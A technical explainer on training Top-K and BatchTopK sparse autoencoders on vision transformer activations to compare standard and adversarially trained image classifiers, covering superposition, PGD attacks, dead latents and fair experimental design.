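# Top-K sparse autoencoders for analysing adversarially trained vision models

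## Adversarial training, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes an activation vector (the list of numbers the larger network produces at one layer for one piece of its input) and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list that the SAE has learned. A Top-K SAE uses at most k directions for each vector. Individual numbers in the vector usually do not match properties of the input that a person could name, such as a colour or a dog's snout, but researchers hope that the learned directions do.

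Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered to raise its error. A model trained this way is called robust, and its counterpart trained on unaltered images is called standard. Since 2019, several groups have reported that robust models differ internally from standard ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained SAEs on both kinds of model and compared each SAE's error in reconstructing its own model's activations. Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, toy models and one language model, and little of it studies vision transformers directly.

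### From an image to the residual stream

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. They called the result the vision transformer, or ViT. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels wide. It cuts a 224-by-224 image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. (The two figures match by coincidence; the Large model maps the same patches to 1,024 numbers.) The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark the patch's place in the image. It also puts an extra vector at the front, the class token (CLS), which belongs to no patch and brings the total to 197 tokens.

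Twelve layers then update the tokens, each in two steps:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\mathrm{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN normalises each vector by rescaling it. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing vector, so each token has a running total of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, that continues through the whole model. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so information from the patches can affect the answer only if attention moves it to CLS. One image yields 197 activation vectors at each layer, and an SAE learns to reconstruct them.

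### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that is very close to an original image x but that the classifier labels differently, although a person would label both the same. Under the ℓ∞ measure of closeness, no colour value may change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 measure instead limits the Euclidean length of δ.

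The usual way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. For the ℓ∞ measure, each step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss of a model with weights θ on an image with true label y. The attack computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects (Π) the image back inside the permitted range around x. It repeats this for some number of steps, often starting from a random point. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times each and found the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this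 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of images against the current weights, and an ordinary training step then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

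Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained a ResNet-34 (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With standard training, the model correctly classified 93.9% of clean test images but none under an attack of size 8/255. With adversarial training, it classified 71.6% correctly when clean and 45.7% under attack. Standard and robust models therefore tend to differ in accuracy as well as robustness, and any comparison of their internals reflects both differences.

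### Robust and non-robust features

The idea that standard and adversarially trained models use different features comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates positively with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training encourages a model to use both kinds of feature because both lower the loss. Under adversarial training, relying on a non-robust feature can raise the loss because the attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

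To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on wrong labels. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. The perturbations are too small to see, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A fresh network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the real data and 10% for guessing. When they instead chose each new class from the old one by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of every image consistently indicated a wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%. In another experiment, they built a training set containing mainly the features a robust model uses. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's last hidden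 layer responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images, without adversarial attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier.

Researchers dispute how far this explains adversarial examples in general. Ilyas and colleagues allow that attacks can have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and make no direct use of features in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as useful in the way natural ones do. A comparison of SAEs needs only the weaker claim that adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on some signals that a standard model uses, which the relabelling experiments support.

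Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that a robust model's representation is approximately invertible, meaning that something like the original image can be recovered from it, and that its features can be visualised and manipulated directly. Tsipras and colleagues had already observed that the gradients of robust models, viewed as images, look more meaningful to people than those of standard models.

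Allen-Zhu and Li ran the experiment closest to the later SAE work. They reconstructed 100 CIFAR-10 images from a network's learned filters using Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and varied the penalty over its whole range. Filters from standard networks gave sparse reconstructions, and filters from robust networks gave even sparser ones. With a robust AlexNet, the example reconstructions used an average of about 4% or less of the available coefficients. The experiment reconstructed input images, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations, so the result does not automatically apply to SAEs.

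Their explanation for the difference is "feature purification": ordinary training leaves a faint mixture of many other features in each neuron's weights, too weak to matter on natural images but easy for an attacker to exploit, and adversarial training removes it. They prove this for a two-layer network on data whose features are orthogonal. In their proof, the mixture comes from gradient descent rather than from having more features than dimensions.

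### Superposition and interference

Crowding comes in when a network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in. Most interpretability work assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector h is roughly a sum of feature directions v, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_M v_M$$

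From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that the network represents, which is narrower than Ilyas and colleagues' use of the word for arbitrary functions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. This is called superposition, and it requires the features' directions to overlap. In one case, they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

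The cost is interference. The natural way to read feature j out of h is to project h onto v_j. For directions of length one, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is false signal from the other active features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with v_j.

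*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Three directions of length one lie in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting negative values to zero, as the ReLU function does, recovers the original values exactly, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without error. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

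Features can overlap much less in wide networks. Shi and colleagues cite a classical bound showing that any d unit-length directions in m dimensions include a pair whose overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in size. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, so no arrangement improves on the triangle. For 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, sixteen times as many features as dimensions, it is about 0.035. Overlaps that small cause little interference when few features are active at once.

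Gorton and Lewis describe how an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once, so that many small false signals add up on one target. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in toy classifiers with more classes than dimensions, where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. Stevinson and colleagues also saw the predicted structure in small ViTs with a narrow layer inserted before the classifier. They hold that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other things can too. Gorton and Lewis also argue that training for robustness reduces superposition.

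### What the autoencoder adds, and what its error might mean

The feature directions in a toy model can be read from its parameters, but in a trained ViT both the directions and their number are unknown. Inspecting the 768 coordinates one at a time helps little because the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special status, so rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model unchanged. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding important directions, returns at most 768 orthogonal directions, so it cannot capture superposition.

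A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary that can hold many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and these directions need not be orthogonal. For each activation vector, the encoder selects a few dictionary entries and gives each a strength, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions, scaled by those strengths. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring this sum close to the original vector, without labels for what the directions should mean. If the activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary close to those directions is a good way to reconstruct them from few entries.

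The triangle illustrates what affects the leftover error. Suppose an SAE has learned the three correct directions but may use only one at a time, with a positive strength. The error is zero whenever a single feature is active. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the best single direction leaves three quarters of the vector's squared length unexplained. This share would be one half if the two directions were at right angles, and one quarter if they were 60° apart. (For an overlap of c, it is (1 − c)/2.) Moving the directions from 60° apart to a right angle therefore removes their overlap but doubles the unexplained share. If the SAE may use two directions, the error is zero in all of these cases. The error thus depends on how many features are active together and on both the sign and size of their overlap.

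Comparisons between models therefore need care. Gorton and Lewis found that, in ResNet18, a convolutional network, k directions rebuild a robust model's activations more accurately than k directions rebuild a standard model's. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition in the robust model. The triangle suggests at least one other explanation, that the robust model has fewer features active at a time.

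A lower error also does not guarantee a simpler computation. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained matched SAEs on standard and robust versions of the language model GPT-2 Small and found 2.65% less error for the robust one. GPT-2 Small's residual stream is as wide as ViT-B/16's. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that would reproduce each model's behaviour on a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The robust model needed more connections than the standard one to recover 70% of the behaviour (1,000 against 512), but far fewer to recover 95% (2,000 against 16,000).

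## Training a Top-K sparse autoencoder on vision transformer activations

Most groups that train SAEs on ViTs start from the recipe developed for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). To follow it, researchers pass the training images through the frozen ViT and save the activation vectors of one layer. They shuffle the vectors across images, then centre and rescale each one. For every batch, the SAE encodes the vectors, keeps the k largest latents of each, and decodes them, and the researchers adjust its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. After each adjustment, they rescale every decoder direction to length one.

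### Preparing the activations

The ViT's weights stay fixed during this training, so each image has to pass through the model only once if there is room to store the activations. ImageNet, the usual training set, has about 1.28 million training images. ViT-B/16 produces 196 patch vectors per image at each layer, or about 251 million in total, which take up about 386 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing only the CLS tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. Sampling a few tokens per image requires an amount of storage between these two. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) took two random tokens from each image for one of their SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

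Shuffling the patch vectors is important because patches from the same image resemble each other and ImageNet's files are usually stored in one folder per class. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 patch vectors would come from about 21 images, probably all of the same class. The SAE would then adapt to one class at a time, and latents for other classes would go long stretches without activating.

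Gao and colleagues rescale each vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and then dividing the result by its length. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies the recipe to every layer of three ViTs, scales each vector's coordinates to mean zero and variance one, and reverses this after decoding. The rescaled vectors from the two methods differ only by a constant factor (√768, or about 28, for ViT-B/16). Both methods give all token vectors the same length, so all tokens count equally in the loss. Without rescaling, a few tokens with very long vectors could dominate it.

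### One training step

Let x be a prepared activation vector with d coordinates, and let the SAE have n latents. Gao and colleagues define the encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The encoder subtracts the vector b_pre, a learned centre for the whole dataset, from its input, and the decoder adds it back. W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with the centred input is the latent's pre-activation. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions.

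For ViT-B/16 with a 16-fold expansion, d is 768 and n is 12,288. Each of the two matrices has 768 × 12,288 ≈ 9.4 million entries, so the SAE has about 18.9 million parameters. With k = 32, a latent is active on 0.26% of tokens on average. In one pass over ImageNet, this gives about 650,000 activations per latent with patch tokens, but only about 3,300 with CLS tokens.

Before training, Gao and colleagues draw the decoder directions at random and point each encoder row the same way as its decoder direction. They set b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of activations. They then train all the weights with Adam, a form of gradient descent, at a constant learning rate.

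Rescaling the decoder directions to length one after every update makes each latent's size equal to the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so the top k latents are the ones that add the longest vectors. Without rescaling, doubling a direction's length and halving its latent would leave the reconstruction unchanged, but the smaller latent might no longer make the top k. Gao and colleagues found rescaling optional for Top-K SAEs, although it lowered the error slightly.

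### A forward pass by hand

A small example shows why a good dictionary is not enough. Take x = (3, 1) with b_pre at zero, and four latents whose encoder rows equal their decoder directions:

| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.83 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 |

With k = 1, the SAE keeps latent 1 and outputs (3, 0). The squared error is 1.

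With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps latents 1 and 3. The output is 3 × (1, 0) + 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707) = (5, 2), and the squared error rises to 5. The second latent makes the reconstruction worse because the two directions interfere, and the decoder adds the part they share twice. The decoder would output exactly (3, 1) if latents 1 and 3 had strengths of 2 and 1.41, or if it used latents 1 and 2 with their existing strengths.

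The encoder has to learn to correct for this during training. On this input, the gradient lowers both active latents and doesn't change latents 2 and 4, because they played no part in the output. Suppose training changes the encoder rows to (1, −1) for latent 1 and (0, 1.41) for latent 3. The autoencoder then reconstructs (3, 1) perfectly, but for the input (1, 3) the new rows select latents 2 and 3 and give an error of 13, compared with 5 for the original rows. The right strength for latent 3 is 1.41 times the smaller of the two coordinates, and no single row of weights can compute that for every input. In this example the encoder could stop using latent 3, since latents 1 and 2 can represent any vector with positive coordinates. With thousands of overlapping directions in 768 dimensions, the encoder can't avoid the problem by dropping latents, so its weights must compromise between inputs.

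Gao and colleagues measured how much error this adds in practice. They kept the trained SAEs' choice of active latents and searched for the activation strengths that minimised reconstruction error. The error fell noticeably, so part of it comes from the encoder rather than from the dictionary or k. Overlapping directions make encoding harder, so this part may differ between a standard and a robust model.

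Papers also define "largest" differently. Gao and colleagues rank signed values, and their code sets any negative ones to zero. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the k entries with the largest absolute value. In the example, with k = 2, that rule would select latents 1 and 4, whose pre-activations are 3 and −3. Each contributes (3, 0), so the output is (6, 0) and the error is 10. Ranking by absolute value lets each latent represent two opposite directions, so n latents can cover up to 2n directions. Two SAEs with the same k and width therefore have the same capacity only if they also use the same ranking rule.

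### Why Top-K replaced the L1 penalty

Earlier SAEs let any number of latents be active and discouraged large activations with a penalty on their sum, known as an L1 penalty:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that latents understate the strength of their features. Suppose x consists of one feature of strength a along a direction of length one. The latent z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, which is less than a. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the latent is 2.5 and the squared error is 0.25, even with a perfect dictionary. When Gao and colleagues refitted the strengths in SAEs with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average, which is consistent with the penalty having pushed them down. In Top-K SAEs, refitting did not raise or lower the strengths on average.

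The other advantage of Top-K is that the researcher sets the number of active latents per token, called L0, directly by choosing k, which makes it easier to compare two models. Without Top-K, L0 depends on λ only indirectly. The same λ can produce 25 active latents on one model's activations and 40 on another's, so the researcher has to tune λ for each model until the two match. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a case where such tuning fell short. An evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, used the trained SAEs closest to the intended L0, but these still had clearly different numbers of active latents.

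The guarantee holds only for the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues changed k in trained Top-K SAEs, the error kept falling for values slightly above the original k, then rose substantially. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many active latents, fixed this but made results slightly worse at the original k. Plotting error against k for a standard and a robust ViT therefore requires either training a new SAE for each point or using this modified loss.

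### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

In the worked example, latent 4 was not selected, so it received no gradient. If it is never selected for any input, its weights never improve, and it is called a dead latent. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not been active for 10 million tokens. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, which leaves most of the dictionary unused and raises the error.

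Their remedy gives dead latents a task of their own, which is to reconstruct what the live latents missed:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_{\mathrm{dead}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Here z_dead contains the k_aux largest pre-activations among the dead latents and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the second term turns the dead directions towards structure in the error. Once a dead latent's pre-activation is large enough to enter the ordinary top k, the latent is live again. The usual α is 1/32, small enough that the main loss dominates, and k_aux is usually a power of two near half of d. Gao and colleagues used 512 for GPT-2 Small, where d is 768 as in ViT-B/16. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute. Combined with initialising the encoder and decoder in the same directions, it left only 7% of latents dead in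 their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

The 10-million-token rule for dead latents covers a different number of images for each token type. An SAE trained on patch tokens reaches 10 million tokens after about 51,000 images, but one trained on CLS tokens needs almost eight passes over ImageNet. In a short run, a CLS latent could therefore be useless for most of training before the auxiliary loss applied to it. For CLS tokens, a window of one pass or less makes more sense, provided the vectors are shuffled.

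*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to revive in SAEs with lower k, especially those with many latents, and that some SAEs never finished reviving them. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a model that generates molecules, replaces the auxiliary loss with a different method. It reinitializes the weights of dead latents every ten epochs from epoch 20 on, resetting at most 2% of latents each time.

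### Choosing k and the width

Researchers have not settled on values of k and SAE width for ViTs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) used the same settings for six models: two standard supervised ViTs, two models trained without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two trained on pairs of images and text (CLIP and SigLIP). The table compares this study with two others. R² is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs, and FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 1 − R². A dash marks a missing value.

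| | Colin and colleagues | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Pach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, DINOv2, CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Layer | Last or next to last | Every layer | 11, 17, 22, 23 and the final projection |
| Tokens | Patches | All, including CLS | CLS |
| Rule and k | Top-K, 38 | Top-K, chosen for each layer | BatchTopK, 20 |
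| Width | 10-fold (3,840 or 7,680 latents) | Chosen for each layer | 1-fold to 64-fold |
| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet, 50 epochs | ImageNet, 100,000 batches of 4,096 |
| Learning rate | – | 0.0002 | 0.004 at 1,024 latents, 0.0005 at 65,536 |
| Reconstruction | R² from 0.71 to 0.90 | FVU below 0.15 | R² from 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Dead latents | 0% to 2.5% | – | – |

None of these models is adversarially robust, so the table shows what to expect from the method on ordinary ViTs. The figures are not directly comparable across columns, because *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* divides the error by the squared length of the activations instead of their variance, which can only make the result smaller. Within the first column, k and the expansion factor are the same for all six models, but the FVU still ranges from 0.10 for SigLIP to 0.29 for the two supervised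 ViTs. That spread is unrelated to adversarial training, and it is much larger than the 2.65% difference Elimadi reports between a standard and a robust language model. A difference that small between a standard and a robust ViT would therefore tell us little unless the two models matched in everything else.

A larger k lowers the reconstruction error quickly at first and then more slowly. Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs, a variant with a nested dictionary, on the final projection of CLIP. With the width fixed, R² was 31% for k = 1, 61% for k = 10, 67% for k = 20 and 75% for k = 50. The latents also became less specific as k increased. Pach and colleagues scored each latent by the similarity of the images that activate it, with a maximum score of 1, and the average fell from 0.37 at k = 1 to 0.07 at k = 50.

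As k approaches d, reconstruction stops being informative because almost any dictionary can rebuild the vector. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, with k = 512 out of 768 dimensions, many latents were active on a large share of tokens and had effects that were harder to interpret. Reconstruction can also be uninformative at k = 1, since an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every vector by storing a separate direction for each, which would reveal nothing about structure.

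Width helps less than k, and its effect depends on the layer. With k = 20, Pach and colleagues raised R² at the final projection from 70.1% to 79.1% by going from 1-fold to 64-fold. At layer 11 the same change lowered it from 74.7% to 73.5%, although the wider SAE used slightly more latents per image. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error that separates the two influences:

$$L(n,k) = \exp\left(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n\right) + \exp\left(\zeta + \eta \log k\right)$$

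The α here is a fitted constant, not the weight of the auxiliary loss. The second term does not contain n, so increasing n cannot bring the error below it. In their fit for GPT-4, this floor is about 0.20 at k = 32 and still 0.18 at k = 128, as a share of the error from always predicting the mean. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* fitted the same formula to ViTs, and it explained at least 99% of the variation in error for every model and layer. Deeper layers generally needed a larger k or more latents to reach an FVU of 0.15, except for the last two, which needed a smaller k or fewer latents. A k and number of latents that suit layer 4 may therefore be too small for layer 9.

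For patch tokens of ViT-B/16, k = 32 with 7,680 to 12,288 latents is a reasonable starting point. Further SAEs at k = 16 and k = 64 can be used to check that a difference between two models does not depend on the choice of k.

### One budget for every patch

Top-K assigns k latents to every patch, but a patch of clear sky may need fewer, and a patch with a dog's eye, its collar and some grass may need more. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested constraining the average L0 instead.

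Using a fixed k for every patch can distort comparisons between models. For example, one model might have 30 features in every patch, while another has 10 in half its patches and 50 in the other half. Both average 30. With k = 30 and a perfect dictionary, an SAE reconstructs the first model's activations completely but leaves an error on the second model's 50-feature patches. A researcher who looked only at the error might conclude that the second model has more features or more overlap between them, when its features are only less evenly spread across patches.

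BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, addresses this by pooling the budget. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the B × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch:

$$Z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}X + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \text{with } B \times k \text{ nonzero entries in } Z$$

X contains the batch's activation vectors as columns, and b_enc is a bias added to each latent. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, with pre-activations 5, 4, 3, 1 for the first and 2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 for the second. Top-K keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and 2 from the second. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation. Under Top-K, each token has its own penalty for using an extra latent, while under BatchTopK all tokens in a batch have the same penalty.

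Left like this, the code for one image would depend on which other images happened to share its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold θ, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that survived:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\right]$$

A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ. In the two-token batch above, the smallest value kept is 2. Pach and colleagues instead estimate a separate threshold for each latent. With either kind of threshold, L0 is no longer exactly k. For SAEs trained with k = 20, Pach and colleagues measured between 19.2 and 25.1 active latents per image, with the highest count at 64-fold width. A comparison of two models should therefore report the measured L0 of both.

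On GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found lower error for BatchTopK than for Top-K at k = 16, 32 and 64. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mostly the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. Plain image patches may not use few latents in the same way, because BatchTopK favours large pre-activations and does not measure complexity. A token with a long activation vector has larger pre-activations throughout, so without rescaling it would take latents away from tokens with shorter vectors, even if its content were simple.

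*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats allocating active latents as choosing a fixed number of links between tokens and latents. Top-K gives every token k links, but other methods distribute the links differently. The paper also extends the auxiliary loss to latents that are rarely active but not yet dead.

Work from 2026 continues in this direction, so far mostly on language models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features stay active across a text, uses BatchTopK with a fixed threshold for all its SAEs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. It keeps the K highest-scoring latents across all layers, so the layers share one budget, and its auxiliary loss also pools dead latents across layers. A shared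 budget is a drawback for studying robust ViTs. If adversarial training moved information from one layer to another, the robust and standard models would receive different budgets at the same layer, and their errors there would no longer be comparable.

### Reading the training logs

It is useful to log the FVU on held-out images, the mean L0, the share of dead latents, the lengths of the decoder directions, and how often each latent is active, because most faults show up in at least one of these measurements.

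An FVU that stays near 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. The first thing to check is the preparation steps, where a mistake such as rescaling the input but not the target can cause this. The FVU can also be low on average but high on part of the data. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP activations from three image collections. Its FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny ImageNet, but 1.93 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, which is almost twice the error of predicting the average. Logging the FVU separately for each class or dataset reveals such cases.

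L0 should equal k exactly during Top-K training. If it is lower, some tokens have fewer than k positive pre-activations, so removing negative values leaves fewer than k latents active. With BatchTopK, the mean L0 over a training batch should be k, and a different value after training suggests a problem with the threshold. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* includes automatic tests that the batch mean of L0 is k and that every decoder direction has length one. Both tests take little compute, and the second detects a forgotten rescaling step, which might otherwise appear only as a slightly higher error.

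The share of dead latents normally jumps early in training and then declines, as Gao and colleagues' curves show. A share that keeps climbing suggests a faulty auxiliary loss or an encoder and decoder that started in unrelated directions. Dead latents can also be the reason that doubling the width does not reduce the error. In the weather model, width made no measurable difference for the SAEs with the lowest k, possibly because the added latents were dead. Latents can also be active too often. Colin and colleagues set aside those active on more than 10% of patches, which excluded between about 7 and 90 candidates in each model.

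If the vectors are still in class order, the loss should rise and fall regularly, with different latents active in each phase. A sudden spike in the loss more often means that the learning rate is too high. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so an SAE four times as wide needs half the rate. For their GPT-4 SAEs, they also had to cap the size of the gradient. In rare cases the auxiliary loss was an invalid number, so they set it to zero for that step to avoid ruining the run.

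An encoder that counts overlapping directions twice is harder to spot, because the loss curve looks normal. Refitting the strengths of the selected latents on a few thousand held-out vectors reveals the problem. A larger drop in error means that more of the original error came from the encoder.

Stopping training too early is also easy to miss. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the SAE's width, so doubling the width required about 1.5 times as many tokens. If the FVU of one model's SAE has levelled off while the other's is still falling, the gap between the two FVUs partly reflects when training stopped.

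## Making the comparison between two models fair

An SAE's error depends on the model, the tokens being reconstructed, the scale of the activations and how well the SAE has trained. To attribute a difference in error to adversarial training, researchers have to hold the factors other than the model constant, or at least measure them.

### A matched pair of models

The best design trains two copies of the same initial weights, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, on the same images in the same order and for the same number of updates. Elimadi made the GPT-2 pair this way. If the copies started from different random weights, or if one had seen more data, their activations would differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. Even with equal updates, adversarial training with three PGD steps per batch takes about four times as many passes through the network as standard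 training.

Even well-matched models usually differ in clean accuracy, so researchers should report it for both. Researchers who train their own standard model can also save checkpoints during training and pick one whose clean accuracy equals the robust model's. If the SAE error is as low for that checkpoint as for the robust model, lower accuracy alone might explain the robust model's low error.

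The robust model's robustness also needs checking, because papers use "adversarially trained" loosely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the term for copies of ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on images with Gaussian blur or noise, and evaluates them on blurred and noisy images. Those corruptions are not chosen to raise the model's loss, so good accuracy on them is little evidence of resistance to PGD. Testing with a weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. In an early attempt, Elimadi trained a language model against a one-step attack and measured a loss of 1.20 under that attack, but 24.70 under ten-step PGD.

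The usual test of robustness is AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) describes it as a combination of two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The Square Attack helps expose models whose predictions are easy to change even though their gradients are uninformative.

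A fair comparison also needs more than one perturbation size. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) discuss two earlier benchmarks that gave conflicting results on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. They attribute the conflict to the benchmarks' different perturbation sizes and recommend plotting accuracy against perturbation size.

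### Which robust vision transformers are public

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so most researchers will start from public weights. Liu and colleagues released ARES, a platform with code and a collection of standard and robust models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a robust ViT-B/16 from ARES in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. It was trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255. Singh and colleagues published robust versions of the smaller ViT-S, including one with a convolutional stem, which turns the image into tokens with four convolutional layers instead of a single linear map. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) released 36 robust models with *Defense That Attacks*, including seven plain ViTs from Tiny to Large.

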